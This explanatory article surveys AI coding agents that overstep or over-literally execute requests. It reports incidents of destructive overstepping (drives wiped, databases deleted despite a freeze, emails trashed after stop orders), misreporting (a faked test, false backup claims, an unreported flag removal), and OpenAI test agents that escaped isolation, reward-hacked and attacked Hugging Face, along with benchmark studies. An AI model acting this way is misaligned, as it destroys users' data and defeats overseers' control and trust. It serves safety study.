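Software this simple fails the same way whenever the code and circumstances are the same, so people can find the fault. Eisen recovered one seller's pricing rule to six decimal places by watching a web page. A second Steam user, who lost his files after running the script directly, was the first to point out the line that deleted them, and TechRaptor reproduced the loss on another version of Linux. Drawing on GenProg's failures, Weimer suggested asking of any test whether a program could pass it by being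 empty, never finishing or always crashing.

But repeating a failure requires knowing what triggered it. Valve said that only a "handful of users" had lost files and that it couldn't reproduce the problem, according to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*. keyvin's files were gone before anyone found the line.

It is better to find such faults in testing. A participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that people can run an optimizer on a model of the world and inspect its proposals before anything real changes. Sims's creatures fell over in a simulation and the boat burned on a screen, so neither did any damage, but the Steam script ran on people's actual disks.

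Testing programs in advance is less reassuring when the search that produces them can adapt to the test. Charles Ofria, another contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, studied small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to keep them from getting faster at copying, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then rose. His test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared.

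Ofria varied the inputs to match normal conditions. Programs then evolved to speed up only some of the time, and one that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking each family of programs in its normal environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

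## What have language-model agents done to the letter, and what happened?

AI coding agents now write their own deletion commands like the one in the Steam script, sometimes with the same result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs every command without asking its user.

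Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Across all the sources, 158 reports described confirmed harm to somebody, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw that had done no known damage. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

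They found that the model was a cause in 168 reports. The harness was a cause in 218, often because it blocked one way of deleting or reading a file and left another open. Users were a cause in 105, mostly because they had let the agent run without approval. The table breaks down the 168 reports in which the model was a cause. Its last column classifies only the example, since each category contains a mix of cases.

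| What the model did | Reports | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files when asked to archive them | Incompetence |
| Went beyond the task | 50 | Searched the whole home folder for a file in the project | Overeager action |
| Misused a tool | 27 | Got the quotation marks in a command wrong and wiped a drive | Incompetence |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Threw away three days of work with a command the user had prohibited | Disobedience |
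| Lost an instruction during a long session | 28 | Rewrote a project's history after its rules had dropped out of memory | Forgetting |
| Followed a planted instruction | 21 | Read a web page with hidden text and sent out login details | Obeying an attacker |

Wrong goals, excess scope and misused tools together account for 130 reports, and ignored or lost instructions account for 56. One report can appear in several rows, so the two groups may overlap.

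Zhong and colleagues had no category for literal execution, but some of the wrong goals come close to it. One agent replaced a failing software test with a line that checks whether true is true, then reported that the tests passed. Another removed error messages by replacing the user's code with a generic dummy. If those users had asked only for passing tests and no errors, the agents followed their instructions to the letter, much as GenProg did when it "sorted" lists by emptying them.

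The collection may also undercount such cases because Zhong and colleagues left out any report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. That is reasonable in a study of misuse, but it also excludes cases in which a user asked for a deletion and the agent carried it out exactly as worded.

The researchers then built a file system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets the agent undo it. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the damage to be part of the job. So agents may do a good deal of their damage because they can't see it, rather than out of indifference.

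### A folder named "~"

On Macs and Linux machines, a tilde (`~`) in a command stands for the user's home folder, which holds their documents, photos and settings. In November 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mistakenly created a folder named `~`. It later tried to remove that folder by running `rm -rf ~`. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, replaced the tilde with the location of the home folder, so the command deleted everything there.

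Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* gives a full account. Docker sells software for confining agents, so it has a reason to tell alarming stories, but Zhong and colleagues list the same report. Quotation marks around the tilde would have saved the files. The shell did exactly what the agent had typed, so this was a literal-genie failure with the agent as the wisher. The agent's failure toward the user was incompetence, because it had picked the right folder to delete but got the command wrong.

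A similar case the following month is easier to mistake for literal execution. A user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project, and it ran this:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are folders in the project, and the fourth is the home folder. Docker writes that the agent was doing "exactly what it was told", but the user hadn't told it to touch the home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis, made after looking at the log, that the agent "accidentally included" the last item. The command supports this, since no reading of the request calls for the fourth name.

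### The drive in Greece

Tassos M, a photographer in Greece, was using Google's Antigravity, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code, to build a program that would sort his pictures into folders by rating. On November 27, 2025, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files. On Windows, that command deletes everything on the D: drive without a confirmation prompt.

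The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the user couldn't recover the deleted files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval, and he accepted part of the blame. Google said it took such issues seriously and was investigating.

The agent did not choose to wipe the drive as a way to clear the cache. It wrote afterward that its command had targeted the top of the drive instead of the project's folder, and a report in Zhong and colleagues' collection attributes this to a fault in how the software handled quotation marks. According to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, the AI "misinterpreted" the request. The case could pass for a literal-genie failure, because the agent did clear the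 cache if it was on the D: drive, but Tassos could have described the cache in perfect detail and still lost the drive. The closest parallel is the Steam script, which also lost part of a folder's location and deleted everything under the part that remained.

The problem may persist. In a post titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, a user reports that an Antigravity agent wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop on July 21, 2026.

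### A freeze that didn't hold

Replit makes an agent that builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building with it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that he had declared a freeze on changes and that the agent had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

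The agent deleted Lemkin's live database anyway. It held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The agent had told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion, but Masad said Replit kept backups, and Lemkin got the data back.

This was disobedience, because the agent had to show every proposed change before making it and didn't. That holds even if "code freeze" is read literally, so that it doesn't protect a database.

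Many headlines relied on the agent's own account, in which it said it had "panicked". Such accounts are weak evidence. The agent wrote this one after Lemkin had accused it of deleting the database during a freeze, and it made a false claim about the backups that was easy to check. In 11% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it made false claims about what had happened. The commands an agent ran and the instructions it was given are better evidence than its own account.

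### An instruction that vanished

Summer Yue directs research at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer at her home, to her email. She told it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

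The agent began moving old messages to the trash in bulk. Yue could see its commands on her phone, including one with a note calling it the "nuclear option". Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. It carried on, and she ran to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The article includes the agent's apology and its promise that it wouldn't happen again, but no statement from OpenClaw's developers.

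The agent disobeyed the instructions Yue typed, but she believes a summary of the session had left out her order to wait. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction.

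If Yue is right, the agent was carrying out what remained of the request, and clearer wording would not have helped because the words were gone. That would explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. Those orders were new, so they can't have been in the part that the harness had already summarized. The harness may not have passed them to the model until the current job was over. Yue also said she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find telling the agent to "be proactive", and wondered whether she had missed one.

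### Deleting a database to fix a login

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations. On a Friday in April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes the request only as "a routine task" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

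The agent ran into a mismatch in some login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to have been deleted too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

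Railway later recovered everything. Crane said this took 30 minutes once he had reached Railway's chief executive (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway also changed its system so that deletions ordered by software can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made on its website already could be.

Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Crane agrees, and so did the agent when he questioned it, writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and hadn't checked. So the agent acted overeagerly on a wrong belief, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that it was following the wording of its task too closely.

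The wording of a rule did matter, though. The agent's instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule, taken literally, didn't cover what the agent did. Any competent engineer would have seen that a ban on throwing away code applies even more to the customer database. The agent applied the rule that way too, but only after the deletion. It also quoted a blunter rule against guessing, which it had broken as worded.

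Railway's built-in agent once did something similar with a narrower request. The user johanstivenrengifo writes in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that he asked it to analyze a connection error. It deleted the database, set up a new one and left him with an empty disk in place of about 400 megabytes of data. A new database may well have fixed the error, but he had asked for an analysis, so the deletion went beyond his request.

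### Looking for the answers at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company didn't yet know which language model was behind the attack (Willison, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were behind it.

OpenAI had been running the models through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and it ran the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and took some from its database. OpenAI's first explanation was that they had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

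In August, OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It found that one of the models had increasingly cheated during training by searching for hidden files and grading code, and that the training had rewarded this. The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents weren't supposed to be in contact, but some took on goals that others had suggested.

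The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that. The agents went on attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, to become surer that a grader would accept an answer they already had, much as Bostrom's imaginary machine went on making paperclips to become surer that it had made enough.

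Schneier and Raghavan used the incident to introduce their Genie coefficient to newspaper readers. They wrote that the AI "took literally its goal to get as high of a score as possible". That fairly describes how the agents treated the score, but they didn't take the request literally. An agent that did would have attacked the software it was given and, if that failed, reported the failure. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the request was to exploit the target, "not external HF", meaning Hugging Face. It paused, and then another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

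So the best description is runaway execution, along with a breach of the isolation OpenAI had imposed. The reasoning logs are the deciding evidence, since from the result alone, people could reasonably have concluded that the models had misunderstood the assignment.

OpenAI responded by locking away the research model that had done most of the damage, delaying some training, and isolating and monitoring its tests more strictly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its help and said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

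### When initiative helps

The agent that tracked down Simon Willison's stray scroll bar behaved much like the one at PocketOS. Both met an obstacle and looked for anything that might get them past it. But Willison got his bug fixed and could close the extra browsers and delete the screenshot tool afterward, whereas Crane had no way to undo the deletion himself. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the same initiative at PocketOS much less damaging.

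People who have had these failures often keep using agents. Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. Lemkin had complained of made-up data and unwanted changes before he lost the database, yet Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes him as still positive on the eighth day, the day before he found the database missing. He liked the agent's writing and how it responded to his ideas.

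An agent that asked about everything would be safer but often not worth having. Zhong and colleagues describe users who faced hundreds of approval requests in a session and turned the requests off. Others click yes without reading. One user in their collection kept approving commands that deleted his configuration files. Some developers now think a model can take too much initiative. Schneier and Raghavan cite a warning from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, that its latest model may show "excessive proactiveness".

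### The requests that went well

The 290 reports, like Krakovna's list of specification gaming, can't give a failure rate, because people rarely report tasks that an agent did correctly. In Zhong and colleagues' own trial of 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time.

We can't tell from the 158 confirmed incidents how often agents fail this way, because nobody knows how many tasks people gave coding agents over the period or what share of victims posted a public report. As an invented example, if people gave agents 100 million tasks, the confirmed incidents would be fewer than two per million. But if only one victim in a thousand posted a report, the true figure would be 158,000 incidents, or about one in every 630 tasks.

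The reports are also a poor basis for comparing products. Claude Code accounts for 97 of them and GitHub's Copilot for 28, but the difference may reflect how many people use each one, what they let it do and where they complain. Some damage never gets reported because nobody notices it. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the damage, 10% found out only later, and another 8% still didn't know when somebody else reported the problem.

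A company can do better because it can search all of its own records. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had got into another organization's systems, according to an article in The Register quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier and Raghavan's essay. That is about one run in 47,000. But the search was for break-ins during tests, so it doesn't show how often an agent will empty an inbox that somebody asked it to look through.

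## How often do agents overstep ordinary requests in tests?

Researchers measure how often agents overstep by giving an agent a harmless task on a disposable computer and recording everything it does. In one test, the task is to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to a project, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the login details for a live database. A careful agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

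*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 500 tasks, each run on up to 15 combinations of a coding agent and a model, for about 7,500 runs in all. The paper defines an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something on the computer or reads a file listed as sensitive. The average rate of overeager behavior was 10.8%.

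Scripts that imitated a cautious, a moderate and a reckless agent helped select the tasks. A task was kept only if the reckless script did damage that the cautious one avoided, so every task included something an agent could damage, which many everyday tasks don't. A program then checked the record of each run against a list of forbidden actions. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the program had missed no overeager ones, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were not overeager. All of these errors came from one faulty category.

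### Stated and inferred boundaries

Qu and colleagues also wrote two versions of 76 tasks, identical except that one included a block of text stating the "scope of consent", or what the agent could and couldn't touch. Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, overstepped in none of the tasks with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Sonnet 4.6, removing the block raised the count from 3 to 12.

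Following a stated boundary takes less understanding than inferring one. When a task states the boundary, an agent only has to compare each action with the text. Otherwise, the agent has to work out that tidying a folder doesn't include deleting the only copy of a password. Deleting it despite a stated boundary would also be disobedience rather than a literal-genie failure. An agent that is bad at inferring boundaries could therefore overstep at a rate near zero in a test that states the boundary in every task.

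The size of the effect is uncertain. The block may have worked partly as a general warning to be careful. When Qu and colleagues also randomly varied the style of the request, the number of files and other features, leaving out the boundary raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Results on the smaller set of tasks were also unstable. A third model, MiniMax-M2.7, had rates of 21.1% and 6.6% in two rounds without the block.

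A stated rule had a much larger effect on newer models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions that developers had made public, cut each one off partway, and continued it with another AI model playing the user and making up the computer's responses. In one scenario, the agent needs to edit a file but is blocked because the file is read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got around the restriction in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions, once after acknowledging the rule.

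Getting around the lock wasn't obviously wrong when there was no rule, since files sometimes end up read-only by accident and a programmer might reasonably unlock one. But in one session GPT-5.6 Terra found that the file also had a special protective flag, removed the flag, and never told the user.

### Tests built to provoke overstepping

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second test from the "Overeager Coding Agents" team, is designed to bring out as much overeager behavior as possible. It covers 24 kinds, such as collecting passwords or deleting too much. In one task, the user wanted to move an old database to a new format, and all four coding agents copied the live database's login details into a file.

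For each combination of agent and model, a sampling program drew tasks from a pool of 1,000, favoring the kinds that had already provoked overeager behavior from that combination. It also added one or two nudges to each task, in the wording of the request or in extra files. Of 10,000 runs, 1,951 (19.51%) were overeager. Qu and colleagues point out that this rate measures how often SNARE can provoke the behavior, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

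The scoring may have contributed more to the figure than the sampling program did. The program had to spread 360 of every 500 runs evenly across the 24 kinds, and the rate didn't climb as the program learned. The scoring also counted a run as overeager if files appeared or disappeared when the task didn't call for it, even if the user would have welcomed the change.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for rewordings of ordinary requests that led computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard, to cause harm. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator, they kept only tasks that the agent had done five times without harm. A language model then made small changes to the wording, trying up to ten times based on what the agent did, while keeping the request realistic and harmless. Among tasks involving the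 operating system, this led to harm from 72.5% of the starting points with Haiku and 81.6% with Operator. In one case, an agent asked to create an account with limited access turned on password logins for the whole computer.

Repetition alone can produce rates like these. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of causing harm, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of ten attempts caused harm. The automatic judge also overreported harm. In one group of tasks chosen for their severity, it reported harm by Claude 4.5 Opus in 93.3% of cases, but people confirmed only 56.7%. Jones and colleagues tried to count only harm that an agent caused on purpose after misunderstanding what the user wanted, and to exclude slips such as clicking the wrong button.

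Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested computer-use agents for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, possible or sensible. Their 90 tasks fall into three groups:

- The request looks harmless, but something in the files makes it harmful. A user asks the agent to share meeting notes with colleagues, and the document also contains private notes.
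- The request is ambiguous, and the agent has to guess. A user asks it to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and the wrong one deletes everything.
- The request is contradictory or impossible. A user asks it to improve security by turning off the firewall.

Many of these cases are close to literal execution. Across nine models, the agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of runs and finished it in 41.3%. Some models failed to finish because they weren't capable enough. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model from Meta, set out to do it in 88.8% of runs but finished in only 17.7%.

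Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably brought out the behavior, so the 80.8% is also a rate for tasks designed to provoke it. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have surpassed them.

### The same model in different harnesses

"Overeager Coding Agents" and "SNARE" both tested Sonnet 4.6 in the same four harnesses.

| Harness | Overeager runs in *Overeager Coding Agents* | Overeager runs in *SNARE* |
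|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The harness made a large difference in both tests. In SNARE, it accounted for 56% of the variation that the team's statistical model explained, and the choice of AI model accounted for 21%. But OpenHands had the lowest rate in the first test and the highest in the second. Qu and colleagues attributed the low rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. The new scoring rule probably explains part of the jump, because OpenHands could have asked about risky steps and still left unrequested files behind. These tables are a poor guide to which product is safest.

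Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less difference between harnesses in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They gave three harnesses the same task information and business tools, such as email and calendars, and didn't block any overstepping. Average overstepping rates ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%. This suggests harnesses matter mainly through the tools they provide and the steps at which they ask for approval, though the tests also used different tasks and models.

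### What users leave unsaid

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the user leaves out a requirement that the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. A language model simulated those surroundings. The requirements involved privacy, accessibility and the risk of disaster, among other things. The best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios. An agent fails a scenario if it misses an unstated requirement, even if it does nothing forbidden.

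Zhang and colleagues tested four models current in autumn 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed what counted as finishing it and which actions the request did not authorize. For example, a user might ask an agent to search a forum for the cause of an error, without giving it permission to post there. Agents took at least one of the unauthorized actions listed in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates for individual test setups ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

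Agents overstepped about as often when the models were set to reason at length (19.1%) as when they were set to reason briefly (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than instructions planted by an attacker did (17.6%). Overall, agents were not significantly more or less likely to overstep when doing so would cause direct harm.

Agents that checked with the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because a more careful agent might both ask more often and overstep less. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test that uses incomplete instructions, found that agents seldom asked when the limits on a task were unclear, and estimated that asking would have improved compliance only slightly.

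The 19.2% isn't the rate to expect in everyday use either. Zhang and colleagues built some pressure to overstep into each task, and an agent could always take the forbidden action. On the other hand, their count leaves out any overstepping they hadn't listed in advance.

### Everyday coding sessions

Lim and Neo's continued sessions are closer to ordinary work, although the model playing the user steered each one toward a chance to overstep. The results depended heavily on the situation. When every message from the user was a question, the three models still changed files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, with Kimi K3 doing so most often. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available nearby, it used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 of 100, but in some sessions it never came across that login and so couldn't have misused it. About seven in ten sessions got the lowest score on a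 general overeagerness scale from 1 to 10.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real coding sessions from public projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these, or about 1,640 episodes, the agent had gone beyond the task on its own initiative. That is about 8 episodes per 100 sessions. The rate per request was probably lower, since a typical session contained several messages from the developer.

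The agent disobeyed an explicit instruction in 38.3% of episodes, some of which also belong to the first group. It misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%. Many of these misreadings were reasonable guesses about a vague request, such as taking "pagination" to mean endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. About nine in ten episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

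Eight per hundred sessions is probably an underestimate of how often agents went too far, because it leaves out anything the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment. It also covers only coding sessions by developers who publish their logs. Even so, it is the closest of these figures to an everyday rate.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Source of the tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
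| Qu and colleagues, first test | An unauthorized change, or reading a sensitive file | Tasks that separate careful from reckless scripts | 10.8% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues, SNARE | The same, or any unrequested new or missing file | Tasks and nudges meant to provoke it | 19.5% of runs |
| Jones and colleagues | Deliberate, unsafe action against the user's intent | Ordinary tasks, reworded up to ten times | 72.5% of starting points (Haiku, operating system) |
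| Shayegani and colleagues | Setting out to pursue a harmful or senseless goal | Tasks refined until they brought it out | 80.8% of runs |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Missing an unstated requirement | Scenarios with hidden requirements | 51.7% of scenarios (best model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Taking an action listed in advance as unauthorized | Documented cases and variations on them | 19.2% of runs |
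| Lim and Neo | One specific overstep per scenario | Real sessions, continued by a model | 1% to 94% of sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Going beyond the task, with an objection from the developer | Real sessions | About 8 episodes per 100 sessions |

The rates can't be averaged because the studies count different things. SNARE and the tests by Zhang and colleagues both found rates near 19%, but only SNARE can count an unrequested scratch file as a failure.

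### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, published in July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan proposed a common measure of how far an AI's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They argue that the major benchmarks measure what an AI can do but not whether it does what people mean. The measure's name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

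One proposal is to build separate benchmarks for areas such as coding, law, medicine and finance. Each task would contain a tempting option that fits the wording of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. Testers could also repeat one request in several settings, each calling for a different response. The agent would work with real tools in a sealed-off copy of a real system, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Running the same model in several harnesses would show which restrictions work.

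Schneier and Raghavan want to judge agents by their worst behavior and weight each failure by the harm it would do, though they don't give a formula. They also warn that an agent could get a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking endless questions. In an invented example, three agents each get 100 tasks. The first leaves an unwanted file behind in 20 of them, with a harm of 1 each time. The second deletes a company's database once, with a harm of 1,000. The third refuses everything. A simple count of failures would rank the third agent best and the first worst, even though the second did the most harm and the third did no work.

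| Agent | Tasks finished | Failures | Total harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves files behind | 95 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Deletes a database once | 95 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent scores far better than the first on a simple count of oversteps. Weighting by harm reverses that order, but the third agent still scores best unless the score also includes how many tasks it finished.

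Scoring agents by their worst behavior is also flawed, because the result depends on how many runs the testers do. An agent that causes a disaster once in every 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of causing one in a test of 100 runs, and a 63% chance in a test of 1,000. A fair comparison would need the same number of runs for each agent.

### Can people agree on what is reasonable?

Schneier and Raghavan hope the measure could help tell whether the user or the AI is at fault, perhaps even in court. For that, different evaluators would need to reach similar scores. They later compared judging what is reasonable to the work of a jury.

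People mostly agree about whether a particular action took place. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 runs, a person and the AI judge agreed 97% of the time on whether the agent had overstepped. But the researchers had already decided which actions were unauthorized, so the judge didn't need to decide what was reasonable.

The AI judge and a human checker agreed less often when it was less clear what counted as overstepping. Lim and Neo had a person recheck ten sessions in which the user only asked questions, and the person disagreed with the judge on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents. The person didn't think those edits mattered, but under the written rules any edit counted.

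Severity is even harder to judge. Two researchers working with Tang and colleagues agreed 79% of the time on the type of failure, but 71% of the time on how much damage it did. The Genie coefficient would need both judgments, because it would weight failures by severity.

Overstepping is hard to measure partly because "too far" has several meanings. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that use more tools than a request calls for, distinguishes between what the user literally asked for, what the user would actually want, and what an organization's rules allow. An agent might look up an extra record that its user is glad to have, even though company policy forbids it. Someone scoring the agent would have to choose which standard to apply, and that choice can change the rate dramatically. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, one agent created unrequested test or draft files,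 which some users would want and others would delete, in 79% of its runs on system tasks.

EHO Musings, the newsletter that criticized the proposal, would instead measure whether an agent seeks approval before a step that significantly expands what it is doing. This is easier to observe than reasonableness. But someone still has to separate significant steps from harmless ones, which the newsletter's author admits is the hard part.

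### Is the rate falling?

None of these studies establishes a trend across model generations. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections became less frequent between September 2024 and April 2026, although a growing share of them involved broken instructions and false reports of success. Most of their logs don't identify the model, and harnesses and users changed over the same period, so better models may be only part of the reason for the decline.

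Jones and colleagues compared two generations of Claude Opus more directly, using the requests that had caused the most severe harm with Haiku. From version 4.5 to 4.6, the rate fell from 93.3% to 80.0% on operating-system tasks and from 90.0% to 70.0% on tasks involving several applications. The automatic judge, which people often overruled, produced these figures from a few dozen requests that the researchers had picked because they had caused harm with another model.

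Comparing different tests is even less reliable. Two tests by Qu and colleagues share 12 roughly matching combinations of agent and model. The average rate on these was 9.8% in the first test and 22.1% in the second, SNARE. Some model versions differed, but the team mainly attributes the increase to the new scoring and sampling.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports contrary results. In its tests, an agent drifts if it uses data or tools it has no permission for, expands the task, or carries on past the time allowed. More capable models drifted more, and the most capable ones drifted at rates of 43% to 61%, most often by collecting too much data early on. This compares stronger and weaker models on one test, so it doesn't show that each new generation is worse than the last. Drifting was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks analyzed had at least one run that succeeded without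 it.

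## Why have AI companies made models more literal since 2025?

While researchers were measuring how often agents do too much, AI companies were training models to read requests more narrowly. This training produced literal instruction-following, a tendency to do what a prompt states without inferring further requests. OpenAI and Anthropic describe it in their developer guides, mostly to explain why a prompt that worked on an older model might go wrong on a new one.

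In *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI told developers that it had trained the April 2025 model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred people's intent more freely. If GPT-4.1 did something unexpected, OpenAI wrote, one firm sentence about the desired behavior would almost always correct it.

Anthropic similarly trained its Claude 4 models, from the same year, to follow instructions more precisely. It told customers who missed the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models that they might now have to ask for it. For example, someone who wanted a rich analytics dashboard should ask for plenty of features, not just a dashboard.

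When Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, Anthropic warned that old prompts could produce unexpected results because the new model took instructions literally, while earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts of them. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's guide to the next model, says that Opus 4.8 "does not infer requests you didn't make" and doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another unless the prompt tells it to.

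What Anthropic calls literalness includes two changes. The model skips fewer of its instructions, which is ordinary improvement because skipping them is a mistake. It also doesn't guess at requests the user hasn't stated. A company could make the first change without the second.

### Three prompts

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all its current models, warns that when a programmer asks, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, even if the programmer wanted them made. Claude will edit the function if told to change it.

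It's hard to call this a literal-genie failure, because a colleague who got the same message could reasonably send back a list, and a programmer who wanted a list would be annoyed to find the function rewritten. Anthropic offers developers two standing instructions. With the first, the model makes changes by default and infers the most useful action when the request is unclear. With the second, it doesn't change any files without a clear instruction. Neither is right for everyone, because people use the same words to ask for a list of changes and to ask for the changes themselves.

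A second case involves formatting. Suppose a shop owner pastes in eight product descriptions and asks for the price to go at the top of the first one. A human editor would probably move the other seven prices too, since a catalog normally has one layout. Opus 4.8 might change only the first. If the owner wanted all eight to match, that counts as a literal-genie failure, although one more message would fix it. Anthropic advises stating the scope, for example by saying that the formatting applies to every section.

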